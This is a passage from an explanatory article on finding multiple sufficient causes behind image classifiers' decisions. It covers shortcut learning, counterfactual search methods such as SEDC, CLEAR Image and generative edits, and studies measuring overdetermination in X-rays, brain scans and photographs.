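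The paper describes this as greater reliance on the other shortcut, but *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers a different explanation. Suppose the car's body adds 2 points towards the correct class, while the background and the object each add 2.9 points if they point to the correct class and subtract 2.9 if they are misleading. If only the background is misleading, the total is 2 − 2.9 + 2.9 = 2, and the network is right. If training then removes the object's influence, the total is 2 − 2.9 = −0.9, and the network is wrong. The background has the same weight as before, but the object no longer cancels it out. When both cues are misleading, removing the object's influence improves the total from −3.8 to −0.9, as expected from a method that removes a shortcut.

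Alavi proved that a simple linear model behaves this way and checked the prediction on photographs. The test used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and images of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, some with a watermark. Removing the network's dependence on the background lowered its accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Its worst accuracy for any combination of cues rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. The average changes for CLIP, a vision transformer trained on images with captions, also went in the predicted directions. Alavi is the preprint's only author and discloses extensive use of AI tools in the proofs and experiments, so the work would benefit from independent replication.

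Shortcuts also occur in data that nobody has manipulated. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to ordinary test pictures reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, and all the larger models they tested lost some accuracy. Training the network's last layer on pictures with altered textures, which was meant to reduce its dependence on texture, slightly increased the watermark's effect on cartons.

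A December 2024 survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, warns that a network that passes tests for known shortcuts may still rely on unidentified ones instead of meaningful cues. How several shortcuts interact is also poorly understood. *MiMu* (2025), which tested a method for reducing transformers' reliance on several shortcuts, speculates that adding a weak shortcut may make a model depend less on a strong one, but leaves the question to later work.

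### When networks learn several cues

UrbanCars is evidence that networks do not always settle on one cue. Alavi's preprint has a more extreme case, in which small photographs of cats and dogs carried four added marks: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each mark agreed with the label 95% of the time. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch came to depend on all four.

With eight marks instead of four, the networks learned many redundant cues. Changing one mark at a time rarely changed the verdict because the other seven outweighed it. In three of five training runs, the but-for test, which checks only whether the verdict changes, found no shortcuts. A test that measured changes in the raw score found all eight.

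This result probably differs from Shah and colleagues' because of how often the cues disagree. Their digit and vehicle always agreed, so the network could classify the images from the digit alone. Two marks that each match the label 95% of the time, independently, disagree in 9.5% of images. A network that uses only one mark misclassifies some of those images, and these errors keep the gradient for the other mark large.

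The network relied much less on the animal itself than on the marks. It was right 99.2% of the time on images like those in training, but when all four marks pointed to the wrong animal, its accuracy was zero. It had rarely needed to recognize the animal in training, because at least three of the four marks were wrong in only about one image in two thousand, and the marks were tied in slightly more than one in a hundred. After training that made all four marks uninformative, the network identified the animal about 71% of the time in the worst group.

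A network may not learn the harder cue even when the two cues occasionally disagree. Shah and colleagues made their simple feature uninformative in 10% of examples, which limited any classifier that used it alone to 95% accuracy. The complex features still predicted the label perfectly, but the networks did not use them. The networks scored between 98% and nearly 100% on the training examples and about 95% on new ones, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning the complex features. The one-in-a-hundred calculation above shows how strongly a handful of dent-only photographs can influence the weights, but a large network could memorise those photographs without learning what a dent looks like.

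Pretraining on other images can also preserve a network's ability to detect a harder cue. Alavi retrained only the last layer of the cat-and-dog network, and its worst-group accuracy reached just 19%, which suggests that the earlier layers had never formed good detectors for the animals. The same procedure on the bird network, which had been pretrained on ImageNet, reached 95.7%. That network could already recognise birds, so the last layer only had to give this information more weight. An inspection classifier built on a pretrained network may likewise respond to dents internally but hardly use them in its verdicts.

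### Erasing a cue and training again

One way to make a network learn a neglected cue is to erase the cue it prefers and train it again. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing*, used this to outline objects in photographs that had only a label, such as "dog", and no outline. They repeated four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled photographs.
2. Make a heatmap for each photograph and mark the pixels in the top 20% of values.
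3. Replace the marked region with the average colour of the training images.
4. Train the classifier again on the edited photographs, and stop when it can no longer learn to classify them well.

In their example, the first heatmap marked the dog's head and the next marked its body. Together, the regions from all the rounds gave a rough outline of the dog, which they used to train a second network to find outlines. *Multi-Miner* (2020) later varied the number of rounds from object to object and reported that its regions included less of the background.

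Retraining on pictures of headless dogs looks much like the engineer's procedure of removing the scratch and finding the dent, but it changes the network's weights. The heatmap that marks the dog's body therefore comes from a different network than the one that marked its head. This second heatmap shows that bodies contain enough information to identify dogs, and that a network can learn to use it. It doesn't show whether the first network used the body at all.

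Someone who erased the simple feature from Shah and colleagues' data, retrained the model and examined the new explanation would have identified causes that did not affect the original model's decisions. To find out why a classifier rejected a particular part, the engineer has to keep the weights fixed and change only the photograph, as the isolation test does.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, change the training objective and leave the images unchanged. Their method adds a penalty when the output is sensitive to selected parts of the input. An expert can choose those parts. Without an expert, a procedure called "find another explanation" trains a classifier, records the inputs to which it is most sensitive, and trains another with a penalty on sensitivity to those inputs. Repeating this produces several classifiers with different decision boundaries.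 For the metal parts, one might use scratches, the next dents and another stains. Together they would provide a useful list of the evidence in the training photographs, but the evidence each classifier uses would explain only that classifier's decisions.

More recent work generates the missing training images. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) use a generative model to edit an image until a trained classifier's prediction changes. A teacher, either a person or another program, then judges whether the edit changed the feature that really determines the class. If it did not, they add the edited image to the training set with its original label and retrain the classifier.

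Suppose such an edit removes the scratch from a part that also has a dent, and the classifier accepts the result. The teacher labels the edited photograph "reject" because the part is still dented. The training set now includes a photograph of a dent without a scratch, which the classifier needed to learn about dents.

On five datasets, this method raised the average accuracy across groups by 6 to 43 percentage points. One dataset came from an industrial project on rat ovaries, where the task was to distinguish growing follicles from primordial ones by their layers of cells. Growing follicles are usually larger, and the original classifier depended heavily on size. Its accuracy rose from 65.9% to 83.9%. Before retraining, the generated edits changed the classification by changing the follicle's size; afterwards, they did so by changing the cells inside it. The method depends on the teacher's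 judgement. When the teacher answered at random in a test on artificial images, the classifier did no better than guessing.

Less obvious mistakes can also do a lot of damage. An edit that removes the scratch might also smooth out the dent, and a careless teacher might still label the photograph "reject". The classifier would then learn to reject clean metal. In Alavi's bird experiment, swapping in a bird of the other class but keeping the old label in 5% of the edited images lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4% when training covered only the background. When training covered both the background and the watermark, the network tolerated more of these errors.

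## How does repeated counterfactual search list the causes?

When a part has several defects that are each enough to produce the verdict, the verdict changes only after the engineer has edited out all of them. The engineer does not know in advance which defects these are, but can find them by continuing the process that began with the scratch: removing a defect, explaining the edited photograph, and removing the next.

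### Removing defects one at a time

One-by-one removal has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the photograph and note the verdict and the raw score.
2. Find the defect with the largest effect on the score, either from a heatmap or by infilling each defect in turn.
3. Infill that defect with clean metal and leave it that way.
4. Run the classifier on the edited photograph. If it still rejects the part, go back to step 2 with the edited photograph. If it accepts the part, stop.
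5. Put the removed defects back one at a time. If the part still passes with a defect restored, leave that defect in the photograph and strike it off the list.

If the classifier still rejects the part after the engineer has edited every defect out of the image, something else is enough to cause a rejection, such as the background or a smear left by the infill.

For the part with three sufficient defects, the additive score falls from 17 to 8, then to 1 and then to −5. The procedure stops after the third removal with the list "scratch, dent, stain". Step 5 takes nothing off the list, because restoring any of the three defects makes the classifier reject the part again.

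The order of removal can matter in other cases. In White and colleagues' artificial pictures, someone who removed the triangle and then the shared square would reverse the label, and would then find that removing the square alone would have been enough.

The finished list is a minimal counterfactual, a set of repairs that gets the part accepted. A defect on the list may not be enough to cause rejection on its own. For example, if a part has three shallow scratches and any two are enough for rejection, the procedure stops after removing two, even though neither would have caused rejection alone.

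### Testing each defect alone

The isolation test starts instead from a photograph with every defect edited out. Once the classifier has accepted this clean version, the engineer puts back each defect by itself to see whether the rejection returns. Testing *n* defects takes *n* + 1 edited photographs, including the clean one.

White and colleagues define sufficiency in the same direction in CLEAR Image, their explanation program. A segment of a diseased image is a sufficient cause if inserting it into the generated healthy version makes that version diseased. The program calculates this from an equation fitted to the classifier's behaviour, so it does not have to test each segment. In one chest X-ray, the equation gave the healthy version a score of −4.9, or a probability of about 0.01. Inserting one of the original segments raised the score by 11.7 to 6.8, above the 4.6 that corresponds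 to their chosen probability of 0.99. A second segment also passed, so the X-ray had two sufficient causes.

Like LIME's weighted sum, such an equation can be wrong if segments interact. Running the classifier on the composite image avoids that problem and requires only one image per segment.

Removal and isolation gave different lists for the same X-ray. The classifier labelled it healthy only after the program had infilled four segments, including the two sufficient ones. The other two were not enough for a probability of 0.99, but the label stayed "effusion" as long as any of the four remained.

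The engineer should isolate every visible defect, including any that one-by-one removal never reached. Even then, the test finds only single-defect causes. If three faint marks are sufficient for rejection only together, the classifier accepts the part with any one of them alone, and the test finds no cause. CLEAR Image has the same limit by default, since it reports only single segments as sufficient causes.

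### A search over segments

A program that has no list of defects can work with segments, such as LIME's superpixels. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* introduces SEDC (Search for EviDence Counterfactual), which looks for an irreducible set of segments, or minimal counterfactual.

SEDC first infills each segment alone. If none of these edits changes the class, it takes the segment that lowered the original class's score the most and tries infilling it together with each of the others. It then builds on whichever set has lowered the score the most so far. That may be a smaller set from an earlier round, so the search can abandon a poor choice. It stops after the first round in which some edit changes the class. One-by-one removal is a simpler version that never returns to an earlier set.

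In one example, a photograph of a chihuahua had 37 segments. Infilling two near the nose changed the label to "French bulldog". Finding these two segments took at least 73 edited images, 37 with one segment infilled and 36 with two. Finding a set of five would have taken at least 175.

SEDC's answers are always irreducible for a linear classifier, but not always for a neural network. The paper therefore checked the answers for 100 cat photographs by trying every subset of each answer. In 96 cases no smaller set changed the class, and in two cases one did. The check ran out of time on the other two answers, which had 16 and 23 segments. The larger one has more than eight million subsets.

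A ranking of segments by importance cannot replace this search. In the paper's test on 100 cat photographs, infilling the top segments changed the class in 48.7% of cases when LIME ranked them and 61.9% when SHAP, a program that estimates Shapley values, ranked them. Both tests used as many segments as SEDC had needed. SEDC was also usually faster, at 2.8 seconds per image compared with 26 for LIME and 35 for SHAP. It was slower when evidence for the class was plentiful and scattered across the image, as one would expect for images with many sufficient causes.

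The search also needs the score to guide it. When the score is capped, as in the saturation example, infilling the scratch alone lowers it no more than infilling a patch of clean metal. If each defect fills one of 37 segments, trying every set of up to three segments could take 8,473 edited images. A search that kept adding segments might finish sooner, but it would include a lot of clean metal, which someone would then have to remove from the answer.

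SEDC can stop too early if the classifier names the type of defect instead of choosing between "accept" and "reject". Infilling the scratch might change the label from "scratched" to "dented", and SEDC would stop there because the class has changed, although the part is still unfit for use. A variant called SEDC-T continues until it reaches a class chosen by the user, here "no defect". In the paper's test on 2,121 misclassified photographs, with the correct class as the target, SEDC-T reached that class within 15 seconds in 86% of cases.

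### A cause that one-by-one removal misses

Suppose another part has the same scratch but a fainter dent and stain. The scratch is worth 9 points, the dent 4 and the stain 3, and a clean part still scores −5. These are the scores under the additive rule:

| Defects in the photograph | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 11 | reject |
| scratch and dent | 8 | reject |
| scratch and stain | 7 | reject |
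| dent and stain | 2 | reject |
| scratch only | 4 | reject |
| dent only | −1 | accept |
| stain only | −2 | accept |
| none | −5 | accept |

The part has two sufficient causes: the scratch, and the dent and stain together. One-by-one removal infills the scratch, which lowers the score from 11 to 2, and then the dent, which lowers it to −2. The classifier now accepts the part, so the procedure stops with the list "scratch, dent", which leaves out the stain. The part would also have passed if the factory had repaired the scratch and wiped off the stain, which is probably cheaper than removing a dent.

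An isolation test shows that a cause is missing from the list. The classifier accepts the part when the dent is its only defect, even though removing the dent from the original photograph changed the verdict. Something else in that photograph must have contributed to the rejection.

To find it, the engineer restores the dent, forbids editing it, and searches again. Removing the scratch leaves a score of 2, and removing the stain as well lowers it to −1. The two minimal counterfactuals found so far are {scratch, dent} and {scratch, stain}.

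SEDC would have found both pairs, since after choosing the scratch it tries pairing it with each remaining segment in the same round. But when several sets of the same size change the class, it selects the one that lowers the score the most, so it would show the user only the scratch and the dent. It would also miss any counterfactual that needs more edits than the first one it finds.

The engineer can now check for a third minimal counterfactual. It could not contain all of {scratch, dent} or all of {scratch, stain}, because then it would not be minimal. It must therefore leave in place either the scratch or both the dent and the stain. The engineer tries each option, infilling everything else. The classifier rejects the part both times, so there is no third minimal counterfactual.

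These two failed attempts also identify the sufficient causes. Each is an isolation test on a set of defects instead of a single defect. Both end in a rejection, so {scratch} and {dent, stain} are each sufficient on its own.

The engineer could have worked this out from the two counterfactuals without running the classifier again. The duality that Ignatiev and colleagues proved requires a sufficient set to share at least one defect with every minimal counterfactual. The scratch is in both pairs, so {scratch} qualifies. A set without the scratch must include the dent from the first pair and the stain from the second. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) describes the same step in general terms, using standard algorithms for minimal hitting sets to convert one complete list into the other.

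The conversion needs the complete list of minimal counterfactuals. From {scratch, dent} alone, the engineer would have derived {scratch} and {dent} as the sufficient sets, but {dent} is not sufficient. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) includes a theorem that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some minimal counterfactual. The engineer could therefore rule out the stain only if it were absent from every minimal counterfactual, not just the first.

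### Listing every cause

The most direct way to get a complete list of causes is to run the classifier on every combination of defects. Three defects have eight combinations, including the original photograph, and ten have 1,024. A modern classifier can process that many pictures quickly, so this method may be enough when there are only a few visible defects. The engineer can add the rest of the picture as another candidate, in case the classifier is responding to the background.

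Twelve segments have 4,096 combinations, and 37 have more than 137 billion, so White and colleagues infill only combinations of one to four segments. For twelve segments, that takes 793 edited images. This search finds every minimal counterfactual of up to four segments, but it would find none for a part with five defects in separate segments if each defect alone were enough to reject the part.

A more efficient method alternates between searching for sufficient sets and searching for counterfactuals, using each result to decide what to test next. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) applies it to finite automata, simple machines that accept or reject strings of symbols. The method resembles MARCO, an algorithm that finds which constraints conflict when a problem's constraints can't all be satisfied together.

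Each round proposes a candidate for a sufficient set. The candidate must share a member with every counterfactual found so far, and must not contain a sufficient set that is already on the list. On the part with the faint dent and stain, the rounds could go as follows:

1. There are no counterfactuals yet, so the first candidate is the empty set. The program infills everything, and the classifier accepts the part. It then restores the segments one at a time, infilling a segment again if restoring it brings back the rejection. The segments that must stay infilled are the scratch and the dent, so {scratch, dent} is the first counterfactual.
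2. The next candidate has to include the scratch or the dent. The program tries {scratch} and infills everything else. The classifier rejects the part, so {scratch} goes on the list of sufficient sets.
3. The program tries {dent}, and the classifier accepts the part. Restoring the other segments one at a time, as before, leaves the second counterfactual, {scratch, stain}.
4. A new candidate must share a member with both counterfactuals and must not contain the scratch. Only {dent, stain} will do. The classifier rejects the part, so {dent, stain} is the second sufficient set.
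5. No candidates remain, and both lists are complete.

If the photograph has twelve segments and each defect fills one of them, this takes 27 runs of the classifier. Checking all combinations would take 4,096. With only three candidates, the program ends up testing every combination anyway.

The shortcut relies on the earlier assumption that adding a defect never makes the classifier accept a part it would otherwise reject. If that assumption is false, restoring segments one at a time may give a misleading result. Formal methods avoid the problem, but they require reasoning about the whole model instead of running it on a few edited pictures.

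### The cost of a complete list

In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) call a minimal sufficient region an explanation. They proved that, in the worst case, finding another explanation is as hard as finding the first. Accepting a candidate region requires showing both that the classifier gives it the original label and that no smaller part of it gets that label. Problems that combine two checks of this kind form a class called DP, and finding a first explanation and finding another are both among the hardest problems in that class.

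In the proof, the known explanation is the whole image, which gives a search no useful information. The theorem therefore does not rule out that earlier results help in ordinary cases. They clearly help in the alternating method, where each counterfactual eliminates many candidates.

The paper's second result limits the number of explanations an image can have. No minimal sufficient region can contain another, so by a theorem in combinatorics, an image with *n* pixels has at most as many of these regions as there are ways to choose half its pixels (rounding down if *n* is odd). In the paper's example, which reaches this limit, a classifier checks whether at least half the pixels are green and the image is entirely green, so any half of the pixels is a minimal sufficient region.

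The formula applies to segments as well as defects. Three defects can have at most three minimal sufficient sets, but twelve segments can have up to 924, and 37 segments up to about 17.7 billion. Chockler and colleagues therefore used an approximate search in their program, MultEX, which looks for up to ten regions per image by default.

One of the two lists can be long even when the other is short. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* explains that this happens when the sets on one list have no members in common. Suppose a part has ten separate pairs of faint marks, and each pair is sufficient for rejection. There are only ten sufficient sets, but a minimal counterfactual removes one mark from each pair, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, minimal counterfactuals. An engineer could easily read the list of sufficient sets, but a program collecting counterfactuals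 would keep finding new ones for a long time. If each sufficient set had only one defect, the only minimal counterfactual would be to remove all the defects in those sets.

Converting the lists can also take a long time. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case. Modern optimisation software can still solve many such problems in practice. According to the same paper, collecting counterfactuals and computing the smallest hitting set is often more efficient than searching for the smallest sufficient set directly.

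### Borrowing from software testing

Software engineers have a similar problem when a program fails only with certain combinations of settings. In *A Combinatorial Approach to Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues treated each segment as a setting that is either on or off. They used BEN, a tool for locating software faults, to find the combination of segments that changes the class.

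The first batch of edited images covers every pair of segments in all four ways: both infilled, both left alone, and each infilled without the other. One image tests many pairs at once, so an example with 20 segments needed only 12 images. BEN then searches for combinations that appear to cause the class changes and creates more images to test them. If the combination it selects doesn't change the class when applied to the original photograph, BEN takes an edited image that did change the class and infills its other missing segments one by one until the class changes again.

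The researchers tested this on VGG16, a widely used image classifier, with 50 ImageNet photographs. They found a counterfactual for 44 photographs, using about 20 to 25 edited images for each. BEN's combination was enough for 24 of them, usually with one or two segments infilled. The other 20 needed one to five more segments. The method as described has no final step for restoring unnecessary segments, so some of these counterfactuals may infill more segments than they need to.

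BEN failed on six photographs. It stopped with an error on one. On the other five, none of the additional images it generated changed the class. The researchers suspect that the tool needs at least one class change to work from, and suggest testing larger combinations at the start.

Several sufficient causes could produce this kind of failure. The first batch is guaranteed to infill every pair of segments together in at least one image, but not every set of three. If each of 12 images infilled a random half of the segments, the chance that no image infilled all three of the metal part's defects would be about 20%. With six sufficient defects, it would be about 83%. The paper does not establish that this happened with the five photographs, and even when the method succeeds, it gives only one counterfactual per input image.

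In one successful case, infilling a single segment changed the label from "white stork" to "black stork". The method infills segments with black, so the added colour may have caused the change.

### Generating several edits

Generative models can change an image in ways that infilling segments cannot, such as altering its colour or turning one shape into another. Several methods use such a model to produce different edits that each change the classifier's decision. The methods differ in how they keep the second edit from copying the first.

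*Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method called DiVE. It uses a generative model that compresses an image into a list of numbers, called latent factors, and can rebuild the image from them. Ideally, each factor controls one visible property. DiVE searches for several edits at once and penalizes pairs that change the same factors. The penalty depends on the cosine of the angle between the two edits, which is 1 if they change the same factors in the same proportions and 0 if they have no factor in common.

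The researchers wanted to find hidden biases and considered some edits trivial, such as removing a smile to change a smile detector's decision. Two versions of DiVE therefore estimate how strongly each factor influences the classifier and divide the factors into groups. Each edit can change only the factors in its own group, so some edits can't change the most influential factors.

This could fail for the metal part with three sufficient defects. If the scratch, the dent and the stain were in separate groups, each edit could remove only one of them, and no edit would get the part accepted. One of the two versions tries to keep interacting factors in the same group, which may help.

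Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, generate edits one after another, with a lock that lets each new edit change the image only in directions that differ from those of earlier edits. The lock applies to both the latent factors and the pixels, where the method can reset a region to its original content. In their illustration, a classifier responds to a person's hat, bow tie and background. The first edit removes the bow tie, so the second must leave it in place and removes the hat instead.

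The lock had a large effect in their tests. On photographs of faces classified as smiling or not smiling, they measured the diversity of two edits as 1 minus the cosine between them. Their method scored 0.73, while three earlier methods scored between 0.19 and 0.42. On artificial pictures of a square, replacing the lock with random variation reduced diversity from 0.96 to 0.07. Getting the same edit from several runs of a generator is therefore little evidence that no other edit would work.

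The lock resembles the engineer's ban on editing the dent, but it can forbid too much. On the part with the faint dent and stain, the first edit would remove the scratch and the dent. If the lock then protected both regions, the second search would fail, because every counterfactual has to remove the scratch. The engineer found the stain by locking the dent but not the scratch. Bender and colleagues found only one or two distinct edits for each image, but that number alone does not show how many causes there were.

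### Different edits and different causes

If removing the hat, the bow tie or the background alone changes the classifier's verdict, then the verdict required all three. By the duality, they form a single sufficient cause rather than three separate ones, and each edit is a different way to break it up.

If any one of three defects is enough to produce the classifier's decision, an edit must fix all three to change that decision, so the successful edits will look alike. The table gives the diversity score for four versions of the metal part, assuming each edit changes the defects it fixes by equal amounts.

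| The classifier rejects the part because of | Minimal counterfactuals | Diversity of two edits |
|---|---|---|
| any one of the three defects | {scratch, dent, stain} | 0 |
| the scratch, or the dent and stain together | {scratch, dent}, {scratch, stain} | 0.5 |
| any two of the three defects | {scratch, dent}, {scratch, stain}, {dent, stain} | 0.5 |
| all three defects together | {scratch}, {dent}, {stain} | 1 |

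The score is lowest for the part with three separate causes and highest for the part with one joint cause. A high score is useful to someone who wants a choice of repairs, but a method designed to maximise the score may not be good at finding separate causes. The two middle rows have the same score even though their sufficient sets differ, so the engineer would still have to look at the edits.

*Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2026) uses real edits to explain anomaly detectors, which learn what normal images look like and flag anything else. A generator produces several numbered versions of a flagged image, each of which the detector should classify as normal. A second network takes the original and an edited version and predicts which number the generator was given. Because the two networks train together, the generator learns to make the versions recognisably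 different.

In one test, an image counted as normal if it showed the digit one in any colour or any digit in cyan. For the detector that gave the clearest results, the first edit turned a flagged digit into a one and kept its colour, while the second kept the digit and turned it cyan. An image was anomalous only if both its shape and its colour were wrong, so the two edits are alternative repairs for one joint cause rather than evidence of two separate causes.

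Edits can also differ in ways that hardly matter to the detector. When only sevens were normal, the generator made sevens with and without a horizontal bar, and Liznerski and colleagues concluded that the detectors did not rely heavily on the bar. When only ships were normal, the generator mainly varied the background. The second network told the versions apart with an accuracy above 90% in most settings, but this shows only that the edits look different.

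Forcing the edits to differ may also make them less successful. The researchers measured how often a detector gave an edited image a higher anomaly score than a normal test image. The ideal is 50%, meaning the detector could not tell them apart. When only one digit counted as normal, the figures for three detectors ranged from 72% to 81%. The researchers suggest this happened because the generator had to produce varied edits when there were few normal variations.

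A generated edit can even change the classifier's decision without removing any of the original causes. In Bender and colleagues' tests on a classifier for blond hair, one edit darkened the hair and another added a beard. The beard is new evidence against "blond" even if the hair stays the same, probably because few of the men in the training photographs were blond. If a generator made a dented part pass by painting a reflection over the dent's shadow, the engineer would learn something about the classifier, but would be wrong to list the reflection as a cause of the original rejection.

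Liznerski and colleagues also tried their method on MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of industrial products with defects. The edits were correct and looked like undamaged products, but the researchers thought the results offered little insight. An edit that repairs the whole product at once does not show which of several defects were sufficient for the classifier's decision, but it does provide the clean version needed for the isolation test. The engineer can copy the scratch, dent and stain back into it separately, then in pairs, and run the classifier each time.

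## How often do image classifiers have several sufficient causes?

The metal part with three sufficient defects is an invented example, and masking would be a minor problem if real classifiers' decisions rarely had several sufficient causes. Researchers have found multiple sufficient causes in 17% to 92% of the images they studied, which included chest X-rays, brain scans and everyday photographs. The percentage depends on the study and the definition.

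### Chest X-rays

The 17% comes from CLEAR Image, the program that found two sufficient segments in a chest X-ray. White and colleagues ran it on 95 X-rays of pleural effusion. It goes through four steps for each one:

1. A generative network produces a healthy version of the X-ray. The network tends to alter the whole picture, so the program copies only the generated lungs into the original and blurs the seams.
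2. The program divides the X-ray into segments. It starts with the areas where the original and the healthy version differ most. It then divides up the rest by texture and brightness, because the classifier may also rely on areas that the generator barely changed.
3. It replaces segments with their healthy counterparts, in every combination of one to four, and runs the classifier on each edited X-ray.
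4. It fits an equation to the results. Each original segment still in the picture adds a fixed number of points to a score, and the logistic formula turns the score into a probability.

Unlike LIME's weighted sum, this equation can represent overdetermination, because a second sufficient segment can raise the score by many points while barely raising the probability.

White and colleagues count an X-ray as overdetermined if at least two of its segments would each push the healthy version's probability of disease above 0.99. They found this in 17% of the 95 X-rays, or about 16. With so few cases, the rate in a larger sample could plausibly be between 11% and 26%.

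Step 3 produced a different set of figures, for how many segments the program had to replace before the classifier called the X-ray healthy:

| Fewest segments replaced | Share of X-rays |
|---|---|
| one | 17% |
| two | 30% |
| three | 24% |
| four | 24% |
| no success with up to four | 5% |

So in 83% of the X-rays, no single segment passed the but-for test. If adding a diseased segment never makes an X-ray look healthier, a minimal counterfactual with two or more edits implies at least two sufficient sets, which means at least 78% of the X-rays had several sufficient sets of segments. Most of these X-rays aren't counted in the 17%, either because their sets combine several segments or because a single segment was enough for the verdict but not for a probability of 0.99.

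The higher figure is the relevant one for how often removing the main cause will leave the verdict unchanged. The 17% covers only cases in which two places in the lungs would each have been enough on its own to produce the verdict.

It is also less certain, because the program infers sufficiency from the fitted equation. In the journal version, the program fits this equation to X-rays with at most four segments replaced. An isolation test on an X-ray with twelve segments replaces eleven, which is far outside that range. The program compares the equation's predictions with the classifier's output (0.44 and 0.43 in one example), but only for the counterfactuals, which also have at most four segments replaced. The program described in White and colleagues' 2021 preprint also used random combinations of segments, which would have covered a wider range.

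A sufficient segment guarantees the result only if the other segments don't lower the score too much, though White and colleagues claim that it does so whatever the other segments contain. In their example, one sufficient segment brings the score to 6.8, which is 2.2 above the level needed for a probability of 0.99. CLEAR Image sometimes finds segments that lower the score, and one worth −3 would bring it below that level.

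The way the program draws its segments probably makes overdetermination look rarer than it is. If replacing any single segment doesn't change the verdict, the program makes the segments larger and tries again. A large enough segment could cover two separate patches of fluid, and the verdict would then seem to have only one cause.

Only the artificial pictures in the study have a known right answer. White and colleagues show one example from their 100 test pictures. Its equation gives a probability above 0.99 only when the square is present along with the triangle, the thin outline or both, which matches the rule.

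An equation that only adds points can represent this rule. It could start at −15 and add 14 for the square and 6 each for the triangle and the outline. But it cannot represent a rule that rejects a part for either of two pairs of faint marks, A with B or C with D, and for no other pair. A and B together must add enough points for rejection, and so must C and D, so the four marks must total at least twice the points needed. But A and C together must add too few points, and so must B and D, so the four marks must also total less than twice the points needed. CLEAR Image lets the user add terms for pairs of segments, which removes the contradiction but makes the equation harder to read.

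### Brain scans and a planted disease

Arudkar, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Morphometric Explanations for Deep Learning Based Neuroimaging Classifiers*, tested regions of the brain instead of segments. They trained a network to recognise Parkinson's disease in MRI scans, and it classified 77.9% of the test scans correctly. They then trained a generator to change the network's verdict by stretching and shrinking parts of the brain. It succeeded with more than 98% of scans in each direction, from healthy to Parkinson's and the reverse.

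The generator can change many parts of the brain at once. To find out which changes mattered, the researchers divided the brain into five regions and ran two tests on each. In one test they kept only the changes in that region, and in the other they undid only those changes.

| Region | Its changes alone turn "healthy" into "Parkinson's" | Its changes alone turn "Parkinson's" into "healthy" | The edit fails without them (to "Parkinson's" / to "healthy") |
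|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 14.1% | 0% / 0% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 57.8% | 0% / 0% |
| 3 | 8.9% | 53.1% | 0% / 0% |
| 4 | 52.6% | 78.9% | 0% / 1.6% |
| 5 | 93.2% | 99.2% | 0% / 4.2% |

The paper defines the figures in the last column as the share of edits that still work without the region, but interprets them as the share that fail. The interpretation must be correct, because the definition would mean that no edit worked without region 1, yet changing region 5 alone changed the verdict in over 90% of scans.

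Arudkar and colleagues conclude that no single region was necessary and that region 5, which contains the midbrain, was usually sufficient.

The edits from "healthy" to "Parkinson's" add signs of disease to a healthy brain. The changes in region 5 alone were enough to produce the new verdict in 93.2% of scans, and the changes in the other four regions together were enough in all of them, so 93.2% of scans had two separate sufficient causes. The changes in region 4 alone were enough in 52.6% of scans. Regions 4 and 5 must therefore each have been sufficient alone in at least 45.8% of scans (52.6% + 93.2% − 100%).

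The edits from "Parkinson's" to "healthy" started from scans that already had the Parkinson's verdict. Altering region 5 alone changed the verdict in 99.2% of them, so the region passed the but-for test and nothing was masking it. Altering the other four regions but not region 5 changed it in about 96%. Either edit is usually enough, like removing either the hat or the bow tie in the earlier example. Any set of features sufficient for the Parkinson's verdict must therefore include something from region 5 and something from elsewhere, which makes the set a joint cause.

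The generator may have made the healthy brains look more severely diseased than the real patients' brains, giving the classifier more evidence of Parkinson's than it needed. Its repairs may also have added evidence against Parkinson's, as the beard did against blond hair. The researchers found that the probability changed smoothly as they strengthened an edit, and that reversing the edit pushed the scan further towards its original class. This suggests that the network responds to the size of a change, so an edit could easily overshoot.

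To check the method, the researchers also added an artificial disease to the scans of about half the participants, chosen at random from people with and without Parkinson's. Each altered scan had either shrunken white matter in the cerebellum or a deformed right ventricle, and both changes were in region 5. A second network learned to recognise this disease with 99.8% accuracy. When the researchers repeated the region tests, region 5 was both necessary and sufficient in more than 99% of scans, and no other region was necessary or sufficient.

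This control is useful because a method that always found redundant causes would have found them here too. The near-zero figures for Parkinson's are therefore more likely to reflect how that network works. But the control does not show that the method can identify two causes when there are two. No scan had both planted changes, and the region test could not have distinguished them if one had. A better test would plant the changes in different regions and include some scans with both.

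The planted disease also produced a case of masking. On average, the edits that made unaltered scans look diseased used only one of the two planted changes, while the edits that made diseased scans look healthy repaired both. Either change is enough to make a scan look diseased, so the generator could succeed without learning to add the second. Someone who looked only at the edits to unaltered scans would have missed one of the two changes the network had learned to detect.

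### Everyday photographs

Researchers have run much larger counts on photographs of animals and objects. In 2019, Carter, Mueller and colleagues published an early method for finding "sufficient input subsets", parts of an input that are enough to get an output close to the original. The method uses backward selection, which starts with the whole input and discards features one at a time, according to *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022).

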